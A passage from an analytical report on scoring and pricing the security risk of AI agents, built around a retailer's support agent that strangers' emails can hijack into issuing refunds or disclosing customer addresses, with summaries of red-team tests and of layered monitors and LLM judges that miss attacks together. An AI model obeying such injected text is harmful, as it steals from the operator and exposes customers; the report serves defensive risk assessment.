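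The base is the CVSS version 4.0 score. The factor sum is the total of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed instructions exist, and 0.50 if the flaw is theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

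An assessor might rate the support agent like this:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Issues refunds without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can read and write, within limits |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in emails leads directly to actions |
| Context | 0.5 | Uses a few kinds of record |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Responses vary, within software limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Assessors could trace 65% of its actions |
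| Memory | 0.5 | Remembers only the current conversation |
| Changing identity | 0 | Always uses its own account |
| Other agents | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | Can't change its own prompt or tools |
| Total | 4.5 | |

The flaw is that a stranger's email can hijack the agent. The attacker needs no account, no special conditions and no help from an employee. If the assessor rates the harm to confidentiality and integrity as low, the base score is 6.9. The retailer's own testers have hijacked the agent, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 1.35, which brings the total to 8.25. The retailer's filter caught only 38% of rewritten attacks, so its defences count as partial. Multiplying the total by 0.83 for partial defences gives a final score of 6.9.

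OWASP classes scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or more as Critical, so the support agent is at the top of Medium. A second assessor might rate opacity as 1 because a third of the agent's actions can't be traced. The score would then be 7.0, which is High. The score would also be High, at 8.3, if the assessor kept OWASP's default assumption that defences are weak until shown otherwise.

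OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, despite their decimals, so users should not average them. They should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical, but act on a difference that crosses a boundary, such as between 6.8 and 7.2. That kind of difference can come from a small scoring change, as when half a point on one of ten factors moved the support agent into the next band.

OWASP adds the ten ratings together, which assumes that half a point of autonomy adds as much risk as half a point of opacity. But for the retailer, autonomy lets a hijacker take money, while opacity mainly slows the investigation afterwards.

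Test results have little influence on the score. Cutting the retailer's attack success rate from 10% to 2% would change the score only if the assessor moved the defences to another of the three levels. Even the strongest defences lower the score by only a third. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

The formula raises the scores of mild flaws the most because they have the most room below 10. In OWASP's worked examples, the score for an attack that makes an agent misuse its tools rises from 9.4 to 9.9, while the score for slow manipulation of an assistant's goals rises from 2.1 to 7.1. For flaws like the second, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw. That is often good advice, but the large increase is weak evidence for it, because even a harmless flaw in the support agent, with a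 base score of zero, would get 4.4 before mitigation.

Seven of OWASP's ten examples score as Critical and the other three as High, with weak defences assumed for all ten. A security team that followed the advice to ignore differences within a band would give all seven Critical examples equal top priority.

### Multiplying four ratings

AIVSS scores one flaw at a time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) scores a whole system, by asking what would happen in the worst case:

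system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact.

An assessor rates the system as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on four factors. *Criticality* is how much the organisation depends on the system. *Autonomy* is how far the system can act without approval. *Permission* covers what it can read, change or delegate, and *impact* is the most harm a single incident could plausibly do.

The support agent is medium on all four measurements. Customers would notice if it failed, but staff could answer the mail. It acts alone within limits and can read sensitive records and make some changes. A hijack could be expensive without threatening the company. Its score is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, and the returns-policy assistant's is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 1.

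The tier determines how many of the AI Controls Matrix's controls the organisation should apply: a basic set for low risk, most of them for medium and nearly all for high. The Cloud Security Alliance puts a shop's support chat that issues refunds in the medium tier because the company could correct the chat's mistakes. It bases this judgement on a description of the consequences rather than a score.

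The Cloud Security Alliance publishes no boundaries between the tiers, so an assessor can't tell which tier a score of 16 falls in. Its paper describes the ratings as a five-point scale but shows only three levels. Its example of a high-risk agent has ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the printed score is 48. No combination of ratings from 1 to 3 multiplies to 48. Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* describes the method as using ratings from 1 to 4, with tiers starting at 7 and 25, which doesn't match the Alliance's paper. An organisation that adopts the method has to set its own scale and boundaries, and it can't compare its scores with those of a company that chose different ones.

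Multiplying the four ratings can give very different systems the same score. An essential, highly autonomous system with narrow permissions and little potential for harm has ratings of 3, 3, 1 and 1. A minor system that only makes recommendations, but holds powerful credentials that could do great damage, has ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both score 9, but the first needs a fallback for when it fails, while the second needs fewer permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore advises assessors to keep the four ratings alongside the score.

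It also points out that a small improvement to one factor can lower the total a lot, which is true of the score but not necessarily of the risk. If managers had to approve every refund, the support agent's autonomy rating could fall from 2 to 1, halving its score to 8. How much the risk fell would depend on how many improper refunds the managers rejected. The loss from refunds would fall by more than half if they caught 70%, as in the earlier test of export requests, but not at all if they approved everything without reading it.

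### Deriving feasibility from evidence

Two assessors can read the same documents and give different ratings. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a framework meant to limit this by tying every rating to a file that someone else can inspect. The framework produces a separate result for each attack technique in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

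The assessor first scores each control from 0 to 3 against written criteria. For rate limiting, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour. If the evidence is missing, the score is 0.

Software then combines the controls into *mitigations*, the defences that MITRE lists for each technique. A mitigation can have mandatory controls and alternative controls. Its strength is the score of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest alternative control, whichever is lower. For example, if a mitigation requires access control (which scores 2) and either a usage limit (1) or abuse detection (3), its strength is the lower of 2 and 3, which is 2.

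Finally, the software rates how feasible each technique is. It treats some mitigations as core, because they block the attack directly, and others as optional. It works down this table and stops at the first condition that holds:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | A core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
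| 0 | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one at least 2 |

Huang and colleagues applied the framework to five open-source AI projects. They used 15 of its 62 controls, those that a public code repository might contain evidence for, and these covered 54 techniques. They then recalculated the results as if each project had raised eight of the controls to 3. They summarised each project with an index, calculated by multiplying each technique's feasibility by its impact and adding up the products. They couldn't tell how people would use the software, so they set every impact to 2, which made the highest possible index 54 × 3 × 2, or 324.

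| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3 before | Techniques at level 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell for every project, but each project's most feasible techniques stayed at level 3. The eight improved controls included vulnerability scanning, fixed software versions and incident response, but not access control, usage limits or abuse detection. If one of these last three is essential to a core mitigation and is missing, the technique stays at level 3 however much the other controls improve.

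KServe's index improved by 14 points, entirely because seven techniques moved from level 1 to level 0. These seven were already hard to carry out, and the 19 easiest techniques were just as easy afterwards. A manager who saw only the index would miss this and think the project had become 7% safer. Huang and colleagues call the index a rough summary and prefer to count the techniques at each level, which requires no arithmetic on the levels themselves.

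They also made real changes to copies of two projects, adding a list of software components and an automated code scan. In each project, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0.

The framework assumes that the attacker already has the necessary access, for example as a supplier, a user or an insider, and can keep trying. It doesn't estimate how many attackers there are or how often they succeed, so a feasibility level is not a probability. Level 3 means that the assessor found no evidence of a core defence. A technique could be at level 3 for the support agent because nobody documented a control, even if testers succeeded in only 2% of their attempts.

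Assessors still disagreed when they used written criteria. When a second assessor scored two of the projects, the two assessors gave the same score for 18 of 30 controls (60%) and were within one level on 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. However, in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. That difference matters most in the framework, because a single 0 can put a technique at level 3. Most of the disagreements were about cases where a project described a practice in its documentation but had no file to show that anyone enforced it.

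### Bringing detection into the score

None of these formulas has a separate term for how quickly someone would notice an attack. One AI company, probably NVIDIA, includes such a term in its safety framework. It multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64, the range that three ratings from 1 to 4 would produce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed this framework along with 11 others and gave it 0% for defining its method precisely.

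The framework covers catastrophic risks from advanced models, but the same calculation works for the support agent. The product rises with risk only if a high observability rating means the harm is *hard* to notice, so the table calls this rating "difficulty of detection". The table compares two harms before and after the retailer improves its alerts.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Score |
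|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds, before | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Improper refunds, after | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| One customer's address disclosed, before | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| One customer's address disclosed, after | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Both scores halve because multiplying the factors gives detection the same effect on both harms, even though faster detection limits only the loss from refunds and can't undo the disclosure.

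It can also count detection twice. If the assessor gave refunds a severity of 2 on the assumption that staff would stop a theft within five hours, that rating already includes the speed of detection. An assessor can avoid this by rating severity for an attack that nobody notices for a fixed time, such as a week.

*CORTEX* (2025) also starts by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and then adjusts the result for governance and context. It bases likelihood on how often a type of incident appears in a public database. A type in the top quarter scores 5, and a rare or emerging one may score 1 or 2. This is firmer than a guess, but the counts depend on what people notice and choose to publish, and they don't show whether a particular system is exposed. Prompt injection would get the same likelihood rating for an agent that reads strangers' email and for one that reads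 only its owner's files, unless a later adjustment separated them.

### Why relabelling can reverse a ranking

Suppose an assessor rates the likelihood and severity of two risks from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two ratings to score each risk. The first risk has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 1, so it scores 4. The second has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, so it scores 6 and ranks higher.

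Because the ratings are ordinal, the assessor could just as well have labelled the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 10, which keeps them in the same order. The first risk would then score 10 × 1 = 10 and the second 2 × 4 = 8, which reverses their ranking even though neither risk has changed.

The right ranking depends on what the levels stand for. Suppose each step on either scale is a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 2 means one successful attack a year, and a likelihood of 4 means 100. A severity of 1 means a loss of $100 per attack, and a severity of 3 means $10,000. A risk with likelihood 4 and severity 1 then costs 100 × $100 a year, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 costs 1 × $10,000. Both come to $10,000, but multiplying the levels gives scores of 4 and 6, which makes the second risk look 50% worse.

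In this case, adding the ratings gives the right answer, since both sums are 5. When each step multiplies the quantity by ten, the ratings behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The sum would be wrong if each step added a fixed amount instead. An assessor who knows the quantities well enough to tell which kind of scale applies can skip the ratings and multiply the quantities directly, as when estimating risk in money.

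### Sums, products, averages and worst cases

The choice of rule can matter as much as the ratings. In this table, an assessor has rated three of the retailer's agents from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. The weighted average gives half the weight to harm and a quarter to each of the other two factors.

| Agent | Exposure to strangers | Harm | Difficulty of detection | Sum | Product | Weighted average | Worst rating |
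|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 24 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Payroll | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Stock ordering | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3.0 | 3 |

The sum ranks all three equally. The product puts stock ordering first, the weighted average puts payroll first, and the worst rating puts stock ordering last.

A *sum* lets a good rating make up for a bad one. This is reasonable when the factors contribute to harm separately, but not when one can prevent the harm altogether. If no stranger could reach the payroll agent, its high harm rating would matter much less for outside attacks.

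A *product* of ratings better reflects the fact that there is no risk if attacks never succeed or never do harm. But if the rating scale starts at 1, even a system that attackers can't reach gets a positive score. A product also gives more weight to factors that have several ratings. If an assessor rated autonomy and permission separately, and both mostly reflected what the agent's tools can do, the same fact would count twice.

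*Weighted averages* make the assessor's priorities visible. The Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric, a separate scheme for rating AI models, normalises and weights inputs that include attack success rates. Averaging success rates is sound if the tests are comparable. Weights don't solve the problem with ordinal ratings, because a weight of one half on harm means something different if the top level of harm is ten times as bad as the next one than if it is only slightly worse.

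A *worst-case rule* scores each risk by its worst rating and ignores the rest. In the relabelling example, it ranks the two risks in the same order before relabelling (4 against 3) and after (10 against 4). The order stays the same only because the relabelling changed both scales in the same way. The rule still assumes that a 4 for exposure is as bad as a 4 for harm.

Worst-case rules can also fail to distinguish between systems. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version of their framework, in which the weakest control always set the strength of a mitigation and no control could stand in for another. All five projects scored the maximum of 324 before and after the improvements. The researchers suggest trying a rule on a few typical projects first, and relaxing it if more than about 90% of techniques are rated at the top level.

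One advantage of their standard version is that improving a control can never raise a technique's feasibility. They proved this for every possible combination of scores, using software that searches for counterexamples. An assessor can check any scheme for the same property. The proof doesn't show that they chose the right core mitigations, which remains a matter of judgement.

Combining the scores of several flaws in one system raises the same problem. According to the Delegation Risk Framework's page, researchers have proposed averages, maximums and models of how attackers chain flaws together, but no method is standard. An average is the worst choice because adding a trivial flaw would lower it. The retailer can report the highest band any flaw reaches and the number of flaws in each band.

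### When a rough ranking is enough

People who use these scores can answer that they only use them to decide which systems to examine first. An organisation with 200 AI systems can't measure them all, and a rough ranking that everyone produces in the same way is better than testing the systems whose owners worry most. Pete Chronis, who helps lead a council of security chiefs at the Cloud Security Alliance, similarly argues that its four-factor score lets companies match their spending on governance to their exposure, so that they protect powerful agents and move faster elsewhere.

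This is a good defence when the systems are far apart. The support agent is rated higher than the returns-policy assistant on all four of the Cloud Security Alliance's factors, so it ranks higher however anyone spaces the levels. More generally, the spacing can't change the order of two systems if one is rated at least as high as the other on every factor and higher on at least one.

With two factors rated from 1 to 4, there are 16 possible combinations of ratings and 120 pairs of different combinations. In 84 of those pairs, or 70%, one combination is at least as bad on both factors. With four factors rated from 1 to 3, the share falls to 37.5% (1,215 of 3,240 pairs). In all the other pairs, the order depends on how the levels are spaced, which nobody has specified. Adding factors makes a score look more thorough, but it leaves more of the ranking to the arithmetic. (Real systems may do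 better than these shares suggest, because powerful agents tend to have high ratings on several factors at once.)

A scoring formula can give consistent results without being accurate. Two assessors who apply it to the same ratings will always get the same ranking, even if it puts the wrong system first.

The retailer can find the doubtful cases by moving each rating one step and checking whether the tier changes. Suppose it sets the high-risk threshold at 24. The support agent scores 16, but it would score 24 if any one of its four ratings rose to 3. The retailer should treat the agent's tier as undecided and use the test results it already has to decide. The returns-policy assistant would score only 2 after a one-step increase, so its tier would not change.

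Another option is to assign tiers without arithmetic. OWASP is developing a companion to AIVSS that uses decision trees, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The retailer could build a short tree from the features that Natanzi and Tang consider most urgent in combination: whether outsiders can write to anything the system reads, whether the system can reach private data, and whether it can act without approval. A system with all three features gets the full set of tests. The support agent has all three, but the returns-policy assistant does not, because it can only search published pages. The retailer can still debate whether these are the right questions, but the answers don't depend on the choice of labels.

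## Combining measurements into expected losses

A tier tells the retailer which systems to test first, but it doesn't show how much money attackers are likely to take. Once the retailer has tested the support agent, it can estimate that amount:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × attack success rate × average loss per success.

The retailer assumes 60 attempts a year, and 2% of the test attacks succeeded, so it should expect 60 × 0.02, or 1.2, successful attacks a year. When staff noticed a hijack in the exercises, they took five hours to detect and stop it, and a thief could take $30,000 in that time. The expected annual loss is therefore 1.2 × $30,000, or $36,000. The 95% interval for the success rate gives 0.65 to 2.2 successful attacks a year, which puts the expected annual loss between about $20,000 and $66,000.

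This calculation treats every success as a theft of refunds. In the test, two of the ten successes disclosed a customer's address instead. The retailer should estimate the cost of disclosures separately, because that cost doesn't grow by $6,000 an hour.

### How FAIR breaks down a loss

The best-known method for this kind of estimate is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". It then divides frequency and magnitude into smaller factors that an analyst can estimate. The table applies the main terms to the retailer.

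| FAIR term | Meaning | Retailer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss | 60 a year (assumed) |
| Susceptibility | The probability that such an act causes a loss | 2% |
| Loss event frequency | The first figure multiplied by the second | 1.2 a year |
| Primary loss | What the event itself costs | $30,000 |
| Secondary loss | What other people's reactions cost, and how often they react | Not yet estimated |

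Secondary losses arise when customers, regulators or others respond to the incident. FAIR gives their frequency as a percentage of loss events. If 10% of hijacks led to claims and fines of $100,000, secondary losses would add an average of $10,000 to the loss from each hijack and $12,000 to the yearly total.

The standard also lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. The list is a useful check for omissions. For example, the retailer's $30,000 covers only the refunds and leaves out the staff time spent on the incident and the 21 hours when the agent was out of service.

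An analyst can break down the first two terms further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers contact the system and how likely they are to act when they do. Susceptibility depends on the attackers' capability and the strength of the controls, and FAIR expresses both as percentiles of the attacker population. The FAIR Institute lets analysts work at whichever level they have data for, so the retailer can use the susceptibility its attack test measured directly instead of guessing these percentiles.

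The 2% figure is right only if real attackers resemble those in the test. If six of the 60 attempts came from people who had studied the agent as thoroughly as the testers who reached 30%, the retailer should expect 54 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.30, or 2.88, successful attacks a year. The expected loss would be $86,400.

### FAIR for AI systems

An extension called FAIR-AIR applies the method to AI. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* starts from five sources of risk: employees' unapproved use of AI, building a foundation model, hosting a model, using a vendor's managed model, and attacks by criminals. The analyst describes the organisation's situation, writes specific loss scenarios, quantifies them with FAIR, decides which to treat, and compares the options. A typical result is a 5% chance in the next year that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot,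 at a cost of $5 million. The expected annual loss is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000.

FAIR-AIR adds questions suited to AI, but the arithmetic is unchanged and the results still depend on good inputs. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* works through an example of an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day and emails them about security problems. It assumes that one scan in 200 produces an email that could lead to a legal dispute costing $50,000 to $250,000. The article gives this as 2.5 such emails a week, but 500 scans a day would produce 2.5 a day, or about 912 a year. The yearly loss would then be $46 million to $228 million, far above the article's estimate of $6 million to $12 million.

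The article also estimates that controls costing $80,000 would reduce the loss to under $50,000 a year. The main control is a person who must approve each email before it goes out. If that person caught 70% of the bad emails, as the retailer's manager did with improper export requests, about 270 a year would still go out and cost at least $13.5 million.

### Simulating a year

An expected loss is an average over many possible years, and few of them will cost exactly $36,000. In some years no attack will succeed, and in others several will. To find out how likely each outcome is, an analyst simulates the year many times:

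1. Draw a number of attempts and a success rate from their plausible ranges.
2. Draw the number of successful attacks that these imply.
3. Draw a loss for each successful attack, and add them up.
4. Repeat the first three steps, typically 10,000 times.
5. For each amount of money, calculate the share of simulated years in which the loss was higher.

In one simulated year, the software might draw 60 attempts and a success rate of 2.6%, or about 1.6 successes on average. It might then draw two successes, with losses of $24,000 and $41,000, for a total of $65,000. The totals from all the simulated years form a *loss exceedance curve*, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year.

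Each input needs a distribution, and FAIR doesn't prescribe one. A common choice is the *triangular distribution*, which an analyst specifies with a minimum, a most likely value (the mode) and a maximum. Its mean is the sum of the three divided by three, so a wide range can move the mean far from the mode. Suppose the retailer thinks that 60 attempts a year is most likely but that the number could be anywhere from 6 to 600. The mean is then (6 + 60 + 600) ÷ 3, or 222, and the expected annual loss rises from $36,000 to $133,200. The estimate almost quadruples only because the retailer is unsure how many attempts there will be.

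We can calculate the support agent's curve without a simulation if the number of attempts and the success rate stay fixed. When successes are rare and independent, the number per year approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *m* successes a year, the chance of exactly *k* is e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!. For an average of 1.2, the chance of a year with no successful attacks is e⁻¹·², or about 30%.

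The table gives points on two versions of the curve. In the first, staff notice every hijack, and each costs $30,000. In the second, one hijack in 20 goes unnoticed for 100 hours and costs $600,000, as would have happened in one of the 20 exercises.

| Yearly loss | Chance if staff notice every hijack | Chance if one in 20 goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 70% | 70% |
| Above $50,000 | 34% | 36% |
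| Above $100,000 | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Above $500,000 | Almost nil | 5.8% |
| *Expected annual loss* | *$36,000* | *$70,200* |

The median year costs $30,000 in both versions. The expected losses differ because of the unnoticed hijacks, which won't happen in most years. A retailer that could absorb a loss of $100,000 but not $600,000 should worry most about the 5.8%, which can't be worked out from either expected loss.

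### What each change is worth

The retailer can use the same formula to compare possible improvements. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) separates controls that make losses less frequent from controls that limit the size of each loss. The table includes one control that makes losses less frequent and two that limit their size. It is based on the assumption that staff notice every hijack.

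| Change | Successes a year | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| Halve the success rate to 1% | 0.6 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Detect hijacks in 2 hours instead of 4 | 1.2 | $18,000 | $21,600 |
| Cap refunds at 5 an hour | 1.2 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| All three | 0.6 | $3,000 | $1,800 |

Halving the detection time cuts the total duration from five hours to three, because containment still takes an hour, so the loss falls by less than half. The cap reduces the loss most because it cuts the thief's rate from 30 refunds an hour to five.

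Adding up the savings from separate changes overstates what they save together. On their own, the three changes save $18,000, $14,400 and $30,000, a total of $62,400, but the retailer can't save more than the $36,000 it expects to lose. Together they save $34,200. If the retailer introduces the cap first, halving the success rate saves another $3,000 instead of $18,000.

The cap also has effects that the table leaves out. The agent issues about 3.4 refunds an hour on average, so even if honest requests arrived at random around the clock, about one hour in eight would have more than five, and some customers would have to wait. A capped hijack would also be harder to notice because the money would be lost more slowly, and if it lasted 30 hours instead of five, it would cost $30,000 again. The retailer should therefore raise an alert whenever the agent reaches the cap several hours in a row.

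The existing $200 limit can't replace the cap, because it applies to each refund separately and a thief can request any number of them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) found a similar problem in groups of agents, where controls that checked one action at a time let total exposure reach as much as 48 times the risk limit. A running budget for the whole group kept exposure within the limit, provided that the software deducted the correct amount for each action. If the retailer later runs several refund agents, they should share one cap.

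### The number nobody measured

The retailer measured the success rate and the response times, but it assumed the number of attempts, 60. This assumption affects the result as much as any control. If the true number were 30, the expected loss would be $18,000, the same as after halving the success rate. If it were 10, the loss would be $6,000, the same as with the cap. If it were 600, the loss would be $360,000.

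Published rates of prompt injection differ widely and don't settle the question. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. More than 90% of these contained only hidden material such as lists of skills, with no instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one per 78,000 addresses. The table applies these rates to the retailer's 600,000 messages.

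| Source of the rate | Attempts a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Web survey | 8 | $4,800 |
| Retailer's assumption | 60 | $36,000 |
| Résumés with hidden instructions | Under 600 | Under $360,000 |
| Résumés with any hidden injection | 6,000 | $3.6 million |

None of these is a good estimate for the support agent. A hidden list of skills wouldn't hijack it, and few injections on web pages involve refunds. The table shows that two careful counts can differ widely when they cover different kinds of text. Job applicants have an obvious reason to influence the software that reads their résumés, and a thief may have as good a reason to write to an agent that pays refunds. The rate can also change. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites a Google report of a rise in malicious attempts on the web between late 2025 and early 2026.

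Other analysts also lack data on how often incidents occur. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) assumes one to ten threat events in a FAIR scenario, with five the most likely. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 31 public incidents to check the size of losses, such as Knight Capital's $460 million loss from faulty trading software in 2012, but explicitly does not use them to estimate frequency. Insurers would normally estimate frequency from records of past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that frequency tables based on claims will eventually exist for AI, but warns that they will become outdated quickly and hide large differences between systems built on the same model.

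Conventional security has better data. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, point out that FAIR lacks a complete procedure for estimating frequency from an organisation's own data. They trained a model to predict which computers would have a security incident the following week, using 12 weeks of records from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations. Given one machine that went on to have an incident and one that didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time. The retailer can't use this approach for a single agent with few known incidents.

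An operator can improve on a guess at the number of attacks by dividing the attacks its filter catches by the filter's recall. Suppose reviewers check every alarm for a year and confirm 57 hostile messages. If the filter's recall is 95%, the true number of hostile messages is about 57 ÷ 0.95, or 60. If attackers adapt and recall is only 38%, it is about 57 ÷ 0.38, or 150. The range of 60 to 150 doesn't include attacks that arrive by routes the filter doesn't check.

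The number of attempts may also change when the retailer adds a control, because attackers respond to what they stand to gain. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates when cheating stops being worthwhile for someone who cares only about the average payoff. If G is the gain from undetected abuse, C the penalty if detected and T the payoff from honesty, the person cheats only when the probability of detection is below

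(G − T) ÷ (G + C).

Suppose a thief faces a penalty worth $20,000 and would earn nothing by being honest. With $30,000 to gain, the chance of detection must exceed 60% to deter the thief. If the cap cuts the gain to $5,000, that threshold falls to 20%. "Detection" here must mean that the thief is punished, which is much rarer than staff noticing a hijack. The cap might therefore reduce attempts as well as losses, but the retailer shouldn't include that benefit until it sees fewer attempts.

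### Counting a control twice

The retailer's profile states that its filter misses 5% of attacks and that 2% of attacks on the agent succeed. An analyst who sees both figures may multiply them:

60 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $30,000 = $1,800.

Multiplying the 2% by the filter's miss rate is wrong because the testers measured the 2% with the filter on, so it already accounts for the attacks that the filter stopped. The extra multiplication counts the filter's effect twice and understates the expected loss by a factor of 20. The mistake is hard to spot because $1,800 is a believable result for a well-protected agent.

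To avoid counting a control twice, the analyst should list beside each rate the controls that were running during the test. Those controls must not appear again as separate factors.

The same error can occur in the other half of the formula. Suppose the retailer's bank recovers 40% of the stolen refunds. This lowers the average loss from $30,000 to $18,000, but hijacks still occur 1.2 times a year. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* therefore puts recovered funds in a separate term and never counts them as contained attacks.

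### Layers that fail together

Starting from the success rate with the filter off avoids counting the filter twice, but multiplying that rate by the filter's overall miss rate can still underestimate the loss. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed without the filter. Multiplying by the filter's 5% miss rate gives a predicted success rate of 0.5% and an expected loss of $9,000 a year. But in the test of the complete system, 2% of attacks succeeded, which gives an expected loss of $36,000 a year. The prediction was too low because the filter caught only 80% of the attacks that would have worked, compared with 95% of all attacks.

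Multiplying the failure rates of different layers of defense is valid only if the layers fail independently, and some attacks have a single feature that defeats several layers. For example, an instruction in an unusual language might get past both a filter and the model behind it.

Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If *q*꜀ is the probability that one cause defeats both layers, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their miss rates the rest of the time, the probability that both fail is

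*q*꜀ + (1 − *q*꜀) × *q*₁ × *q*₂.

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures have no common cause, both miss 0.25% of attacks. If one attack in 100 has a feature that defeats both, the figure rises to 1.25%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a rare common cause can account for most joint failures when the separate failure rates are low. Layers that rely on different technologies are less likely to share a cause of failure.

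Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on software that approves or blocks agents' actions. One layer was a set of 174 pattern rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. For two pairs of layers, the table shows how often both layers missed the same action, out of 560 that they should have blocked.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted by multiplying | Measured |
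|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For the two judges, multiplying the miss rates understates the risk almost fivefold. For the rules and the judge, the result was close to the prediction, probably because they work in different ways, although seven shared misses are too few to establish that they are independent. Yang also found that making one layer more accurate doesn't always make the combination safer. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

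No attacker adapted to the defences in these tests. Even so, the rules missed 53% of the actions in a set they had not been designed for.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) treats multiplication as an approximation for controls that act on separate steps of an attack, and recommends modelling overlapping controls together. The retailer avoided this problem by testing the whole system. If an analyst has only a separate miss rate for each layer, the cautious choice is to use the lower one, since the two layers together can't miss more than the better one does alone.

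### A study that priced three controls

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, carried out the whole calculation on a working system, from attack tests to dollars. They built a question-answering service that could search 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. It ran on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. They attacked it with Garak, an automated testing tool, first with no controls and then with each of three:

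- *Access control* keeps the service from retrieving sensitive documents for users who lack the right attributes.
- *Redaction* finds names and other personal details in retrieved documents and replaces them before the model reads the text.
- An *output filter*, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, applies a set of rules to each answer.

There were five types of attack. Some tried to extract personal data, and others gave the model hostile instructions, either directly or in retrieved text. "Divergence" attacks tried to make the model repeat the attacker's words, and in "attack generation" a second model wrote prompts designed to cause failures. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

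| Attack | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leak | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Injection in retrieved text | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Moulton and colleagues estimated each success rate as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of attempts. With this formula, Laplace's rule of succession, an attack that fails throughout a short test still has an estimated success rate above zero. For example, no successes in 50 attempts gives 1 ÷ 52, or 1.9%.

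Each type of attack had a triangular distribution of losses, with values from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. Each combination of attack and control was simulated 10,000 times. Each run determined whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss from the distribution for that type of attack. The next table gives the average losses.

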